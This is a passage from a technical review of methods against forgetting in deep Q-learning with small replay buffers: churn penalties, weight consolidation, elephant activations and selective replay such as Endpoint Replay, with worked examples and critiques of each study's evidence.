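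Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after an update. Policy churn is the corresponding change in the outputs of a network that chooses actions. A Q-learning agent has no such network, so Tang and Berseth count how often the highest-valued action changes. They cite a 2022 study by Schaul and colleagues, which found that a single update changed the highest-valued action in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer.

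The "chain effect" in the title is a feedback loop. An update causes churn, which changes the agent's value estimates and choice of actions. These changes affect the next update, which causes more churn.

Their method, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L_churn = average of ( Q(s, a; θₜ) − Q(s, a; θₜ₋₁) )² over the reference batch

CHAIN penalises the churn from the previous update, so that the next update partly reverses it. Ideally, the penalty would limit the churn that the next update itself causes, but the agent can't measure this in advance.

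CHAIN has a much shorter memory than MeDQN because it compares the network only with itself one update earlier. Its penalty therefore disappears once the values stop changing, even if they are wrong. If the agent in the two-state example trains on B and applies CHAIN's penalty at A with a weight of 4, the first update lowers Q(A) by 0.36, as before. In the second, the penalty raises Q(A) by 0.14 while training on B lowers it by 0.32. Q(A) eventually settles at about 7.1, which is better than the 6.4 it reaches without a penalty but still far from 10. MeDQN's penalty at A could bring Q(A) back to 10 if the agent kept a copy of the network from before Q(A) fell.

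The right weight for the penalty depends on the scale of the losses, so Tang and Berseth also tested a version that sets it automatically:

λ = β × (running average of the usual loss) / (running average of L_churn)

With β = 0.05, the weighted penalty stays at roughly 5% of the usual loss. The hand-set weights were 50 for Breakout and 100 for the other games. Such large weights are reasonable because a single update usually changes the values very little.

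The CHAIN experiments used Double DQN on MinAtar, with a buffer of 500,000 transitions and six runs per game. Without CHAIN, the preferred action could change in 20% or more of sampled states within 20 updates. In Breakout, CHAIN substantially reduced both value churn and changes in the preferred action. Scores also improved across the games, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest, and the automatic weighting did at least as well as the hand-set weights.

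Tang and Berseth tested whether slower learning alone would help, since smaller updates cause less churn. Halving the learning rate of plain Double DQN raised its average final score from 15.05 to 19.26 in Asterix and from 49.21 to 55.83 in Freeway, so their baseline was clearly learning too fast in these two games. Slower learning hurt TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, and they concluded that lowering the learning rate doesn't solve the problem of churn. But part of CHAIN's gain in Asterix and Freeway may come from smaller effective updates, and comparing CHAIN with the retuned baseline would have shown how much.

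### Memory Merge DQN: a target network made from several copies

*Memory Merge DQN* (Ly, Dazeley and colleagues, 2026) changes the target network but not the loss function. Each time DQN refreshes its target network, it discards the previous copy of the online network's weights. Memory Merge keeps the three latest copies, made 1,000 steps apart, and uses their weight-by-weight average as the target network.

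The average favours copies in which a weight has a strong effect on the action values. To measure this, the agent draws 32 states from the replay buffer and finds the action that the newest copy prefers in each. For every weight j in every copy k, it then computes the average squared gradient of those action values, W. The merged weight is

θ⁻ⱼ = ( Σ W⁽ᵏ⁾ⱼ θ⁽ᵏ⁾ⱼ + λ θⱼ(newest) ) / ( Σ W⁽ᵏ⁾ⱼ + λ )

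where the sums run over the stored copies and λ, set to 0.1, gives extra weight to the newest.

For example, suppose a weight was 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 in the three copies, from oldest to newest, and its sensitivities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. DQN would set the target network's weight to 2.0, while Memory Merge would set it to 1.26. If the weight had almost no effect on the values in any copy, λ would dominate and the result would be close to 2.0.

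Ly and colleagues compared the method with four others on 54 Atari games, with four runs of 10 million steps each. All the agents except PQN, which uses neither a buffer nor a target network, had buffers of one million transitions.

| Compared with | Games where Memory Merge did better | Games where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 41 | 13 |
| Averaged DQN, which averages the predictions of past networks | 29 | 25 |
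| DQN with layer normalisation | 29 | 25 |
| PQN | 28 | 26 |

The comparison with plain DQN is misleading because Memory Merge also used a different activation function and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside each layer on a consistent scale. DQN with these two changes but no merging beat plain DQN in 46 of the 54 games, more games than Memory Merge did. The 29 to 25 result is therefore the fairer comparison, but 54 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about two-thirds of the time.

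Merging seems to change scores in individual games substantially, raising some and lowering others. Compared with DQN with layer normalisation, it raised the score from 6,742 to 28,059 in Asterix but lowered it from 24,604 to 8,031 in Battlezone.

Ly and colleagues also varied the number of stored copies in Zaxxon and River Raid, testing 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. In Zaxxon, nine copies gave the fastest early learning, but three gave about the best final score. Two and six copies did worse than the rest. In River Raid, the number made little difference. They chose three, arguing that very old copies may no longer fit the current value function. The lack of a steady trend in Zaxxon could also be noise, since each setting had only four runs.

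### What gains with large buffers suggest

These gains have the same two possible explanations as those of MeDQN(R) on Seaquest: less interference, or slower and smoother changes in the values.

Several results fit better with the idea that these methods help by making changes slower and smoother. The explicit penalty was less reliable with Double DQN and Rainbow, and Piché and colleagues point out that these agents already have other ways of preventing unstable values. Halving the learning rate also helped Double DQN in both games where Tang and Berseth tried it. The three copies in Memory Merge span only 2,000 steps, or a little over two minutes of play, so they can't restore anything the network lost much earlier.

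These explanations are compatible, because slower changes in value also mean slower forgetting. But none of the three studies tested whether the agent kept correct values that it would otherwise have lost. The true values are known in Four Rooms, so the experimenters could have counted how often an accurate estimate there later became inaccurate, with and without the penalty.

### Elastic weight consolidation

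Penalties on outputs need states at which to compare the old and new networks. A penalty on weights can do without them. The best-known example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 for networks that learn one task after another. When the network finishes a task, the method saves its weights θ* and estimates how important each one is. It then trains on the next task with the loss

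L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the weights. The importance Fᵢ is the diagonal entry for weight i in the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to its weights. For a network trained on squared error, Fᵢ is proportional to the average squared gradient of the output, the same kind of quantity that Memory Merge uses. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values while letting unimportant ones change freely.

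Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a DQN agent that played ten Atari games in sequence, returning to each game several times. The agent had a separate replay buffer for each game and some game-specific parameters, and it used an algorithm to recognise which game it was playing. It learned to play several of the games, while an agent without the EWC penalty kept forgetting them. The EWC agent still scored lower than ten separate networks, each trained on one game.

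The two-state example shows how EWC can succeed and how it can fail. In the original version, Q(A) depends only on the first weight. EWC protects that weight and lets the second change, so training on B reaches the weights (10, −7.5), where both Q-values are correct.

The same problem can be described with different features, (0.6, 0.8) for A and (1, 0) for B, and starting weights of (6, 8). Q(A) and Q(B) still start at 10 and 6, and the inner product of the features is still 0.6. The weights (0, 12.5) would make both values correct, because the rise in the second weight would make up for the fall in the first. But B's loss depends only on the first weight, and EWC penalises each weight separately, so the second weight stays at 8. With λ = 4, and half the squared error at B as the new loss, training stops with Q(B) at 3.5 instead of 0 and Q(A) at 8.5 instead of 10. A penalty on changes in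 Q(A) itself would still lead to the correct weights.

EWC also requires choosing when to save θ*. The obvious time is when training switches from one Atari game to another, but a single game has no such point, and a copy saved early in training predicts mostly wrong values. Software can sometimes detect a switch between tasks, but Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this doesn't help when the data changes gradually.

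An agent could save a new reference copy at regular intervals, as MeDQN does. In the example with the new features, this would let Q(B) reach 0, but Q(A) would then fall to 6.4, as it would without a penalty.

### Weights with slower hidden variables

Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, avoided the need for a reference point by giving every weight a memory of its own past. They used a model of synapses, the connections between brain cells, that the neuroscientists Benna and Fusi published in 2016. It replaces each weight with a chain of variables u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The network uses only u₁, and the others are hidden. They change according to

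C₁ × du₁/dt = learning update + g₁ (u₂ − u₁)

Cₖ × duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁ (uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ) for k > 1

The model behaves like a row of beakers connected by tubes. The value of uₖ is the liquid level in beaker k, Cₖ is the area of the beaker's base, and gₖ is the width of the tube to the next beaker. Learning adds liquid to the first beaker or removes liquid from it. If the change lasts, liquid gradually flows along the row until the later beakers reach a similar level. If the change is brief, the later beakers hardly change, and flow through the tubes brings the first beaker back towards its old level.

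Each beaker has twice the base area of the one before, and each tube is half as wide as the one before, so each variable responds about four times as slowly as the previous one. As a result, an update's influence fades roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is its age. An update 100 times as old as another still has about a tenth of its influence. In an ordinary running average, old updates fade exponentially and soon have almost no influence.

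The model needs no task boundaries or estimates of importance, but it treats all weights alike. In the two-state example, it can therefore only pull the weights back along the path they took while the agent trained on B, and can't move them to (10, −7.5), where both values are right. It can reduce how far Q(A) falls before the agent's next visit to A, but it also slows learning at B.

### CartPole and Catcher with a buffer of one transition

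Kaplanis and colleagues tested the model in a deep Q-learning agent with 30 variables per weight. In their single-task experiments, the agent trained on each transition as it arrived and then discarded it, so there was effectively no replay. They compared this agent with ordinary agents using several learning rates between 0.001 and 0.000001, with three runs of 100,000 episodes per agent.

On CartPole, none of the ordinary agents learned and kept a consistently good policy. The Benna-Fusi agent learned to play perfectly in most cases. On Catcher, every agent learned a good policy, and the ordinary agent learned slightly faster.

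Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the states a skilled agent visits. In CartPole, a skilled agent keeps the pole upright and so stops visiting states where it leans far over. Updates for the upright states can then overwrite the values for the leaning ones, just as training on B damages Q(A). When the pole eventually tips, the agent can no longer recover. In Catcher, the fruit falls from random positions, so even a skilled agent keeps visiting a wide range of states. More exploration didn't solve the problem on CartPole and could make learning less stable.

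They also tested ordinary agents on CartPole with replay buffers of different sizes, with one stored transition sampled per step. When the buffer was too small, the agents' performance was unstable, while the Benna-Fusi agent was stable without one.

This is stronger evidence about forgetting than the gains with large buffers, because the agents had no old experience to replay and the model helped on the task where forgetting seemed likely but not on the other. The range of learning rates also makes it unlikely that the Benna-Fusi agent succeeded only because it learned more slowly. But the result comes from only three runs of one simple task, and the researchers didn't check whether the agent had kept accurate values for the leaning states. The hidden variables smooth out fluctuations in the weights, which could have stabilised the policy without preserving those values.

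The Benna-Fusi model has not yet worked as well on harder games. In initial experiments with a larger DQN on Atari, agents using it had difficulty matching ordinary agents, and Kaplanis and colleagues left finding the reason to future work.

### From weights to policies

In their 2019 paper, Kaplanis and colleagues showed that the beaker model is equivalent to a penalty on distances between weights. If U₁ holds the network's current weights and Uₖ the k-th variable of every chain, the updates are gradient steps on

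L(U₁) + ½ Σ gₖ ‖Uₖ − Uₖ₊₁‖²

with smaller steps for the deeper variables. They doubted that this distance was a good measure of how much the agent's behaviour had changed. A small change in the weights can have a large effect on the outputs, and a large change can have almost none. Piché and colleagues make the same argument for penalising outputs.

Each Uₖ is a full set of weights, so it defines a network with its own policy. Policy consolidation replaces the distances between weights with differences between the action probabilities of neighbouring networks in the chain. Kaplanis and colleagues built it on PPO, not Q-learning, with one visible network and seven hidden ones. On single continuous-control tasks, it matched or outperformed ordinary PPO, again with three runs per setting.

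Kaplanis and colleagues also trained the agent on two simulated walking tasks in alternation, then tested the hidden networks on one of them. All the hidden networks quickly got worse at this task whenever training switched to the other, even the slowest-changing ones, which should have remembered it best. They suspect that matching single actions doesn't preserve whole sequences of behaviour. Another possible cause is that the method compares the networks only in states that the current policy visits, so during training on one task it made no comparisons in states from the other.

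### Storage and knowledge of past states

All these methods use little memory compared with a large replay buffer. The table shows how much memory each would add to the 2013 version of DQN, which has nearly 700,000 weights at four bytes each. The figures exclude the Q-network and an ordinary target network.

| Method | Extra storage | Approximate size | States it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit penalty | None, since the older copy replaces the target network | 0 | The training batch |
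| CHAIN | The weights before the last update | 3 MB | A second batch from the buffer |
| Memory Merge | Three recent copies | 8 MB | 32 states from the buffer at each merge |
| EWC | A reference copy and the importance of each weight | 6 MB per earlier task | Data from the old task when it ends |
| Benna-Fusi | 29 hidden variables per weight | 81 MB | None |
| Policy consolidation | Seven hidden networks | 20 MB | States the current policy visits |

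The Benna-Fusi variables take up about as much memory as 11,500 Atari transitions, so they save memory only if they replace a buffer larger than that. Their extra computation also made training take 1.5 to 2 times as long in experiments where the agent alternated between CartPole and Catcher, even though the researchers combined 64 updates of the hidden variables into one.

With a small buffer, the last column matters more than the size. Like MeDQN(R), CHAIN can protect values only at states still in the buffer. EWC would face a similar problem within a single task, because it would have to estimate each weight's importance from the states still in the buffer.

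## Elephant activations: networks whose updates stay local

Penalties limit the damage an update does to the value estimates for other states, but most of them need an older copy of the network and a sample of states to protect. Researchers have also tried changing the network itself, so that an update for one state barely affects dissimilar ones. Such a network would not need stored states to protect its estimates, which helps when the buffer is small.

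Much of this work concerns the activation function, the rule that turns a hidden unit's weighted input into its output. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

### Sparse representations

The last hidden layer of a Q-network produces a list of numbers, called features, and each action value is a weighted sum of them. A representation is sparse if only a few features are active (nonzero) for any one state. When training changes only the output weights, training on one state cannot change the action values of another state that shares none of its active features. In the two-state example, A had features (1, 0) and B had (0.6, 0.8), so all the interference came from the first feature. If B's features had been (0, 1), training on B would have left Q(A) at 10.

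Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, produced sparse features with SR-NN, a method that penalises any hidden unit whose average activity over a batch exceeds a target. They trained the hidden layers on data from a fixed policy and then froze them. An agent then used Sarsa to learn the output weights from each transition as it arrived, without a replay buffer. Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning whose targets use the action the agent actually takes next instead of the one with the highest estimated value.

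The agent learned well on all four test tasks with SR-NN features, but with features from an ordinary ReLU network it did poorly on all four and learned nothing in Catcher. In Puddle World, a two-dimensional navigation task, the researchers chose five widely spaced states and counted the hidden units that each pair activated in common. Pairs shared an average of 8.8 of the 256 units with SR-NN and 54.0 with the ordinary network. During training, the value estimates for these states came close to the true values, which the researchers had estimated by simulation, when the agent used SR-NN. The ordinary network's estimates were very poor and tended to fall together.

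This is more direct evidence of interference than a low score would be. But freezing the hidden layers made the problem easier than it is in DQN, where every layer keeps changing.

### Fuzzy tiling activations

Pan, Banman and White (2019), in *Fuzzy Tiling Activations*, built sparsity into the activation function, so the network needs no penalty or separate training stage. Their function, FTA, divides a range of inputs into bins and gives each hidden unit one output per bin. With four bins between 0 and 1, an input of 0.3 falls into the second bin, so plain binning gives (0, 1, 0, 0). A small change in the input doesn't change this output, so the gradient is zero and the incoming weights can't be trained. FTA solves this by partly activating nearby bins. With the paper's recommended overlap, the output becomes (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0), which varies with the input.

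The main experiments used 20 bins covering inputs from −20 to 20, so no input in this range can activate more than five bins. On Mountain Car, CartPole and Acrobot, DQN with FTA in its last hidden layer clearly outperformed ordinary DQN, and it performed even better without a target network. All the agents had buffers of up to 100,000 transitions, so these experiments did not test small buffers.

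In Lunar Lander, FTA did not help until Pan and colleagues narrowed the range to between −1 and 1. When the range was too wide, many inputs fell into the same bins, so different states shared features. A range of −0.01 to 0.01 gave little overlap, but the agent still did badly. The researchers think it generalised too little.

### Two sources of interference

In DQN, training changes the hidden layers as well as the output weights. Lan and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on elephant activation functions, examined what this means for a network with one hidden layer:

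Q(x) = Σ uⱼ σ(zⱼ(x)), where zⱼ(x) = vⱼ · x + bⱼ

Here σ is the activation function, zⱼ(x) is the weighted input of hidden unit j, vⱼ and bⱼ are the unit's incoming weights and bias, and uⱼ is its output weight. An update at x₁ changes the output at x in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients, which is now

Σ σ(zⱼ(x)) σ(zⱼ(x₁)) + (x · x₁ + 1) Σ uⱼ² σ′(zⱼ(x)) σ′(zⱼ(x₁))

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The first term comes from changes in the output weights and the second from changes in the incoming weights and biases. (The paper's final formula moves uⱼ² outside the sum, which is wrong in general, but its argument doesn't depend on this step.)

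Sparse outputs shrink the first term but not necessarily the second. The paper's counterexample is Tanh, which is zero at zero but steepest there. If a network with one hidden unit, input and output weights of 1, and a bias of 0 trains at x₁ = 0, the first term is zero for every x because Tanh(0) = 0. But Tanh's slope is 1 at 0 and 0.86 at 0.4, so the second term at x = 0.4 is 0.86. An update that raises the output at 0 by 0.1 therefore raises the output at 0.4 by about 0.086.

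This objection doesn't apply to ReLU, whose slope is zero wherever its output is zero. If two inputs activate no ReLU units in common, both terms are zero. But ReLU outputs are hard to make sparse, because a unit stays active for every positive weighted input, however large.

### The elephant function

Lan and colleagues wanted a function whose output and slope are both close to zero for most inputs. They proposed

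Elephant(x) = h / (1 + |x/a|^d)

The curve is a bell with a flat top. Its height is h, and a sets its width, since the output falls to h/2 at a distance a from the centre. The exponent d sets how steep the sides are. With h = 1, a = 0.2 and d = 4, the output is 1 at zero, 0.94 at 0.1, 0.5 at 0.2 and 0.06 at 0.4. The name refers to the saying that an elephant never forgets.

If this function replaces Tanh in the one-unit example, the slope at 0 is zero, so the second term is zero too. The first term at x = 0.4 is 1 × 0.06. An update that raises the output at 0 by 0.1 therefore raises the output at 0.4 by only 0.006.

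The paper measures a function's sparsity as the share of all possible weighted inputs for which its output is almost zero. The table compares the elephant function with four common activation functions.

| Activation function | Sparsity of output | Sparsity of slope |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 100% | 100% |
| Sigmoid | 50% | 100% |
| ReLU | 50% | 50% |
| Tanh | 0% | 100% |
| ELU | 0% | 50% |

A Gaussian bell curve would also score 100% in both columns. Lan argues in his thesis that the elephant function is sparser than such curves because its top is flatter, but the experiments did not include a Gaussian.

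A narrow bell-shaped activation is useful only if some weighted inputs fall inside the bell. The elephant networks therefore use layer normalisation and start with evenly spaced biases, so that different units respond to different inputs. Training also adjusts each unit's height and width, while d stays fixed.

### A theorem with a strict condition

Lan and colleagues prove that interference between two inputs can disappear. If h = 1, d tends to infinity, and the weighted input of every hidden unit differs by more than 2a between the two inputs, the inner product of the gradients for the two inputs is zero. In this limit the bell becomes a rectangle, with an output of 1 within a distance a of zero and 0 beyond it. Two weighted inputs more than 2a apart can't both fall inside the rectangle, so no unit is active for both inputs.

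No practical network can use this limit. A rectangle is flat everywhere except at its edges, so gradient descent could train only the output weights, as with plain binning.

The condition on every hidden unit is also strict. In the paper's regression experiment, a was 0.08, the input ranged from 0 to 2, and the incoming weights of 1,000 hidden units started at random values between −1 and 1. Even for inputs 0 and 2, which are the furthest apart, about 80 units fail the condition because their incoming weights are within 0.08 of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover this network at the start of training. Its updates can still be local, because the inner product only has to be small, but only experiments can show whether they are.

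### Learning a sine wave one point at a time

The regression task used the same sine curve that Lan and colleagues had used to introduce MeDQN. This time the network received 200 points from left to right and made ten updates on each, with no point repeated later. The table shows the mean squared error over the whole curve after training, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.473 |
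| Sigmoid | 0.458 |
| ELU | 0.452 |
| Tanh | 0.446 |
| SR-NN | 0.406 |
| Elephant | 0.008 |

A network that always predicted zero would have an error of 0.5, so the four ordinary networks retained almost nothing useful. SR-NN did only slightly better, but this test was hard for it because its penalty depends on each unit's average activity over varied inputs, and the stream supplied one input at a time.

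The elephant network's error was about 50 times lower than SR-NN's. Consistent with this, plots showed that the gradient inner product fell quickly to zero away from the current training point with elephant units, even though d was only 8, while each update to the other networks affected the whole curve. The experiment left out layer normalisation and kept a and h fixed, so neither normalisation nor changes to a and h can explain the result.

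In a second test, the researchers trained a ReLU network and an elephant network to fit the whole curve, then changed the target at x = 1.5 from −1 to −1.5. Both learned the new value, but the ReLU network's predictions changed across the whole range, while the elephant network's changed mainly near 1.5.

### Four small tasks with as few as 32 transitions

Lan and colleagues then tested DQN on Mountain Car, Acrobot, Catcher and Pixelcopter, the four tasks on which MeDQN had matched or beaten DQN with a buffer of 32 transitions. They used buffers of 32, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 transitions. The plot in Lan's thesis shows five activation functions: ReLU, elephant, FTA, Maxout and LWTA. Maxout and LWTA divide the units into small groups and keep only the largest value in each group.

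With elephant activations, performance stayed high on all four tasks as the buffer shrank, while it dropped significantly with every other activation function. Each result is an average over ten runs, measured on the last 10% of episodes. The paper reports these results only as plots.

The comparison was fairer than the MeDQN experiments on these tasks. The researchers chose the best of eight learning rates for each combination of task, buffer size and activation function, and adjusted the width of the hidden layer so that all networks had a similar number of weights. They used the same initial elephant settings for all tasks and buffer sizes. One weakness is that the FTA baseline used the range from −20 to 20, which Pan and colleagues had found too wide for Lunar Lander.

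An earlier version of the work, *Elephant Neural Networks* (Lan and Mahmood, 2023), had slightly weaker results. With a buffer of 32 transitions, an elephant network beat a ReLU network with the same buffer on all four tasks. The elephant network matched a ReLU network with a buffer of 10,000 on three of them but did worse in Pixelcopter. The 2025 version added layer normalisation and made each unit's height and width learnable, which may explain the improvement.

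These results support forgetting as an explanation for the failures with small buffers. The ReLU agent had the same small buffer as the elephant agent and a similar number of weights, so neither a shortage of stored data nor a lack of capacity made good performance impossible. But the experiment doesn't separate forgetting from overfitting. With a buffer of 32 and batches of 32, every update on a full buffer uses the agent's 32 most recent transitions. A network with local updates can overfit to them with little harm to its predictions for other states. The researchers also didn't measure interference in these runs.

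All four tasks also have low-dimensional states. The Atari experiments used images, but with a large buffer.

### Ten Atari games with a million transitions

For the Atari tests, Lan and colleagues trained DQN and Rainbow for 50 million frames with buffers of one million transitions. They changed the activation function only in the last hidden layer and kept ReLU in the convolutional layers below it. The table shows final scores averaged over five runs.

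| Game | DQN, ReLU | DQN, elephant | Rainbow, ReLU | Rainbow, elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 309 | 912 | 300 | 402 |
| Battlezone | 21,664 | 26,176 | 24,104 | 19,600 |
| Bowling | 44 | 44 | 27 | 24 |
| Double Dunk | −1.9 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Frostbite | 3,074 | 6,001 | 2,825 | 3,961 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 12,996 | 28,411 | 24,583 | 25,421 |
| Name This Game | 3,573 | 4,847 | 12,321 | 11,384 |
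| Phoenix | 4,346 | 11,110 | 6,442 | 26,033 |
| Q*bert | 11,081 | 15,454 | 14,477 | 16,160 |
| River Raid | 9,560 | 14,339 | 10,054 | 9,563 |

With DQN, elephant activations beat ReLU in eight games, tied in Bowling and lost in Double Dunk. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in the loss or in seven of the eight wins. Elephant activations also had the highest average score of the six activation functions in six games. FTA did better in Phoenix, with 14,055 points, and LWTA did better in Name This Game, with 5,890.

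The results with Rainbow are less convincing. Elephant activations raised the average score in five games and lowered it in the other five, and the confidence intervals are separate only in three of the games with gains, Frostbite, Phoenix and Q*bert. The paper reports that elephant activations clearly outperformed the others with both agents, but it bases this on the median score across games, which doesn't show the even split. Rainbow also kept its usual initial weights and biases, so its elephant units started without the evenly spaced biases used in DQN.

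Layer normalisation might account for some of the gains. The paper describes it as part of the elephant setup but doesn't mention it for the other activation functions. It was also one of the two changes that improved plain DQN in the Memory Merge experiments. A ReLU agent with layer normalisation would have been a useful control.

### What the gradients show

To check whether elephant activations made updates more local, the researchers drew 32 training samples at a time and calculated the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of every pair. This ranges from −1 to 1, with negative values indicating interference and positive values indicating helpful generalisation. They did this for DQN in all ten games, halfway through training and near the end.

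The values for different samples were close to zero with elephant activations, while some were clearly positive or negative with ReLU and the other functions. This supports the proposed mechanism, but only in agents with large buffers. The gradients also don't show whether reducing interference caused the higher scores.

Values near zero mean that helpful generalisation has decreased along with interference. Bengio, Pineau and Precup suspected that many temporal-difference networks with low interference were memorising, and the heatmaps alone can't rule this out here.

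### The cost of local updates

If updates are too local, the agent has to learn separately about states that it could have treated alike. The width a controls this trade-off, and its best value varies between games. In tests on two games, DQN did best with a width of about 0.1 in Battlezone and about 1.2 in Q*bert. The exponent d mattered less, and small values generally worked well. Lan and colleagues have no principled way to choose the width and say it needs careful tuning. The main Atari experiments used 0.1 for every game, so the Q*bert agent beat ReLU even though its width was far from the best value for that game.

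A narrow bell can also make a network less able to learn. If a unit's weighted input is far from zero for every state, its output and slope are both almost zero, so training barely changes it. Lan and Mahmood found that using elephant activations in every layer hurt performance when a network learned to classify handwritten digits two classes at a time. They suspected loss of plasticity and afterwards used elephant activations only in the last hidden layer. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* also reports that the choice of activation function strongly affects plasticity, including how the function behaves where it flattens out.

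The benefit also seems to depend on the learning algorithm. On six simulated robot tasks, Lan and colleagues found no significant overall advantage for elephant activations with PPO or SAC, which train a separate policy network. They tested SAC with buffers of 10,000, 100,000 and one million transitions, and elephant activations were clearly more robust to buffer size only in Swimmer. On a real robot arm, the activations made no difference with a buffer of 200,000 transitions but helped SAC learn faster with 2,000. The robot result averages only five runs on one reaching task.

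### Local updates and consolidation together

Elephant activations and MeDQN's consolidation loss are both meant to prevent forgetting, and an agent could use both. Lan's thesis presents them in successive chapters but reports no experiment that compares or combines them. The two methods' results on the four small tasks come from separate experiments with different tuning, so they don't show which method is better.

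The closest comparison is with a method that penalizes changes to weights, not outputs. On the handwritten-digit task, Lan and Mahmood compared elephant activations with a version of elastic weight consolidation that updates its importance estimates after every sample. With 1,000 hidden units, accuracy was 66.5% for the ordinary network, 70.8% with the penalty and 72.3% with elephant activations. With 10,000 units, the figures were 62.1%, 60.9% and 80.2%. The ranking could differ in Q-learning, because classification has fixed labels and no bootstrap targets.

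Combining elephant activations with MeDQN could weaken part of MeDQN's protection. MeDQN(U) penalises changes at randomly generated states and relies on shared weights to extend the protection to real ones. In a network with local updates, holding the values steady at an impossible state may do little to protect the states the agent visits. MeDQN(R) should be less affected because it uses real states. Running both versions with ReLU and with elephant activations, at the same buffer sizes, could test this.

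## Endpoint Replay: choosing which experience to keep

An agent with little memory could choose which transitions to keep, instead of always discarding the oldest, so that a few thousand represent a much longer history. Researchers call such a selection a coreset. Neighbouring transitions in a game are nearly identical, but dropping most of them without much harm is harder than it seems in Q-learning, because the target for each transition depends on the value of the next state.

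### Four rules for a long-term memory

Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, gave a DQN agent two stores. A small recency buffer took in every new transition, and a long-term memory kept only the highest-ranked ones. They compared four ranking rules:

- Surprise favours transitions with a large TD error.
- Reward favours transitions followed by a large discounted return, whether positive or negative.
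- Distribution matching keeps a random sample of everything the agent has experienced.
- Coverage maximisation removes transitions that have many close neighbours in the memory.

Distribution matching relies on reservoir sampling. The agent gives each new transition a random number and keeps the transitions with the highest numbers. After t transitions, each one has the same chance of being in a memory with M places, however long ago it arrived:

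chance of being in the memory = min(1, M / t)

With 1,000 places and 50,000 transitions, the chance is 2%.

In the main test, a simulated car had to get through five kinds of road junction. The agent trained on one kind after another, with 10,000 transitions each. With an unlimited buffer, it kept its skill at the earlier junctions. With only a buffer of the 1,000 most recent transitions, training on a six-lane crossing made it worse at all the single-lane junctions. Adding a long-term memory prevented this when the agent chose what to store by distribution matching or coverage, but not when it chose by surprise or reward. Isele and Cosgun suggest that surprise failed because a large error marks something the network has not yet learned, so storing such transitions does little to preserve what it has learned. Keeping the transitions with the smallest errors didn't work either.

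Distribution matching was slightly better than coverage at the junctions and clearly better in a grid world. But it gives little space to anything the agent experienced only briefly. When the agent trained on right turns for 2,000 steps and then on the six-lane crossing for 25,000, right turns made up only about 7% of a random sample, and coverage preserved them better.

*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) also uses reservoir sampling. Its method, CLEAR, is an actor-critic method, which learns a policy as well as values. Over a sequence of tasks lasting 900 million frames, CLEAR forgot only slightly more with a buffer of 5 million frames than with one of 450 million.

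An agent can also save space by merging similar experiences. Hafez, Immisch and colleagues (2023), in *Map-based experience replay*, built a map in which each node stands for a group of similar states and each link stores an average action and reward. They tested the map on simulated robots with DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. It held 40% to 80% fewer entries than an ordinary buffer, with mostly small losses in score, but training took 2 to 22 times as long and became less stable. Hafez and colleagues suspect that averaging creates false transitions. When a node moves to fit new data, the action stored on an old link may no longer lead to the node at its other end.

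### Targets that nothing corrects

A selection rule that keeps only real transitions can still cause wrong targets. Parham Panahi and colleagues at the University of Alberta identified this problem in *Endpoint Replay*, published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026. If a coreset contains a transition into a state but none out of it, the agent uses that state's value in a target but never trains it. They call such a target unanchored.

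State C in the earlier two-state example had this problem once A's transition had left the buffer. A recency buffer mostly avoids it because the buffer holds unbroken runs of play, so nearly every next state is also the start of another stored transition. Unanchored targets therefore can't explain why agents with small recency buffers do badly. They appear instead when an agent keeps only selected transitions to save space.

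In an example episode of six steps, the agent starts in state 0, passes through states 1 to 5 and reaches a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. An agent with room for three transitions could keep every second step, or join the steps in pairs and store three 2-step transitions, each with the discounted sum of two rewards, −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. In the table, V(s) is the value of the action the agent took in state s.

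| Isolated transition | Target | Chained transition | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −1 + 0.9 × V(2) | 0 to 2 | −1.9 + 0.81 × V(2) |
| 3 to 4 | −1 + 0.9 × V(4) | 2 to 4 | −1.9 + 0.81 × V(4) |
| 5 to goal | −1 | 4 to goal | −1.9 |

The chained transitions train states 0, 2 and 4, and their targets use only the values of states 2 and 4. V(4) reaches its correct value of −1.9 first, then V(2) reaches −3.44, then V(0) reaches −4.69. The isolated transitions train states 1, 3 and 5, but their targets also use the values of states 2 and 4, which the agent never trains with only these transitions.

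V(4) then depends entirely on how the network generalises. Suppose the network barely distinguishes state 4 from state 3 and gives both the same value, v. Training on the step from 3 to 4 stops changing v only when v = −1 + 0.9v, which gives v = −10. The correct value of state 3 is −2.71; it would be −10 if the agent never reached the goal. If the network instead places V(4) halfway between V(3) and V(5), V(3) is −2.64, which is nearly right.

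So an unanchored target isn't always harmful, and Panahi and colleagues note that the problem may not arise when the coreset contains similar states. Wider gaps between the stored steps make the problem more likely. If the agent keeps one step in ten, each untrained next state comes one step after a trained state and nine steps before the next one. The network will tend to give it nearly the same value as the closer trained state, as in the case that led to −10.

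### Two buffers and a mixed batch

Endpoint Replay builds its coreset from chained 10-step transitions, as follows:

1. New transitions enter a small recency buffer.
2. When a transition leaves that buffer, the agent moves it to a temporary store.
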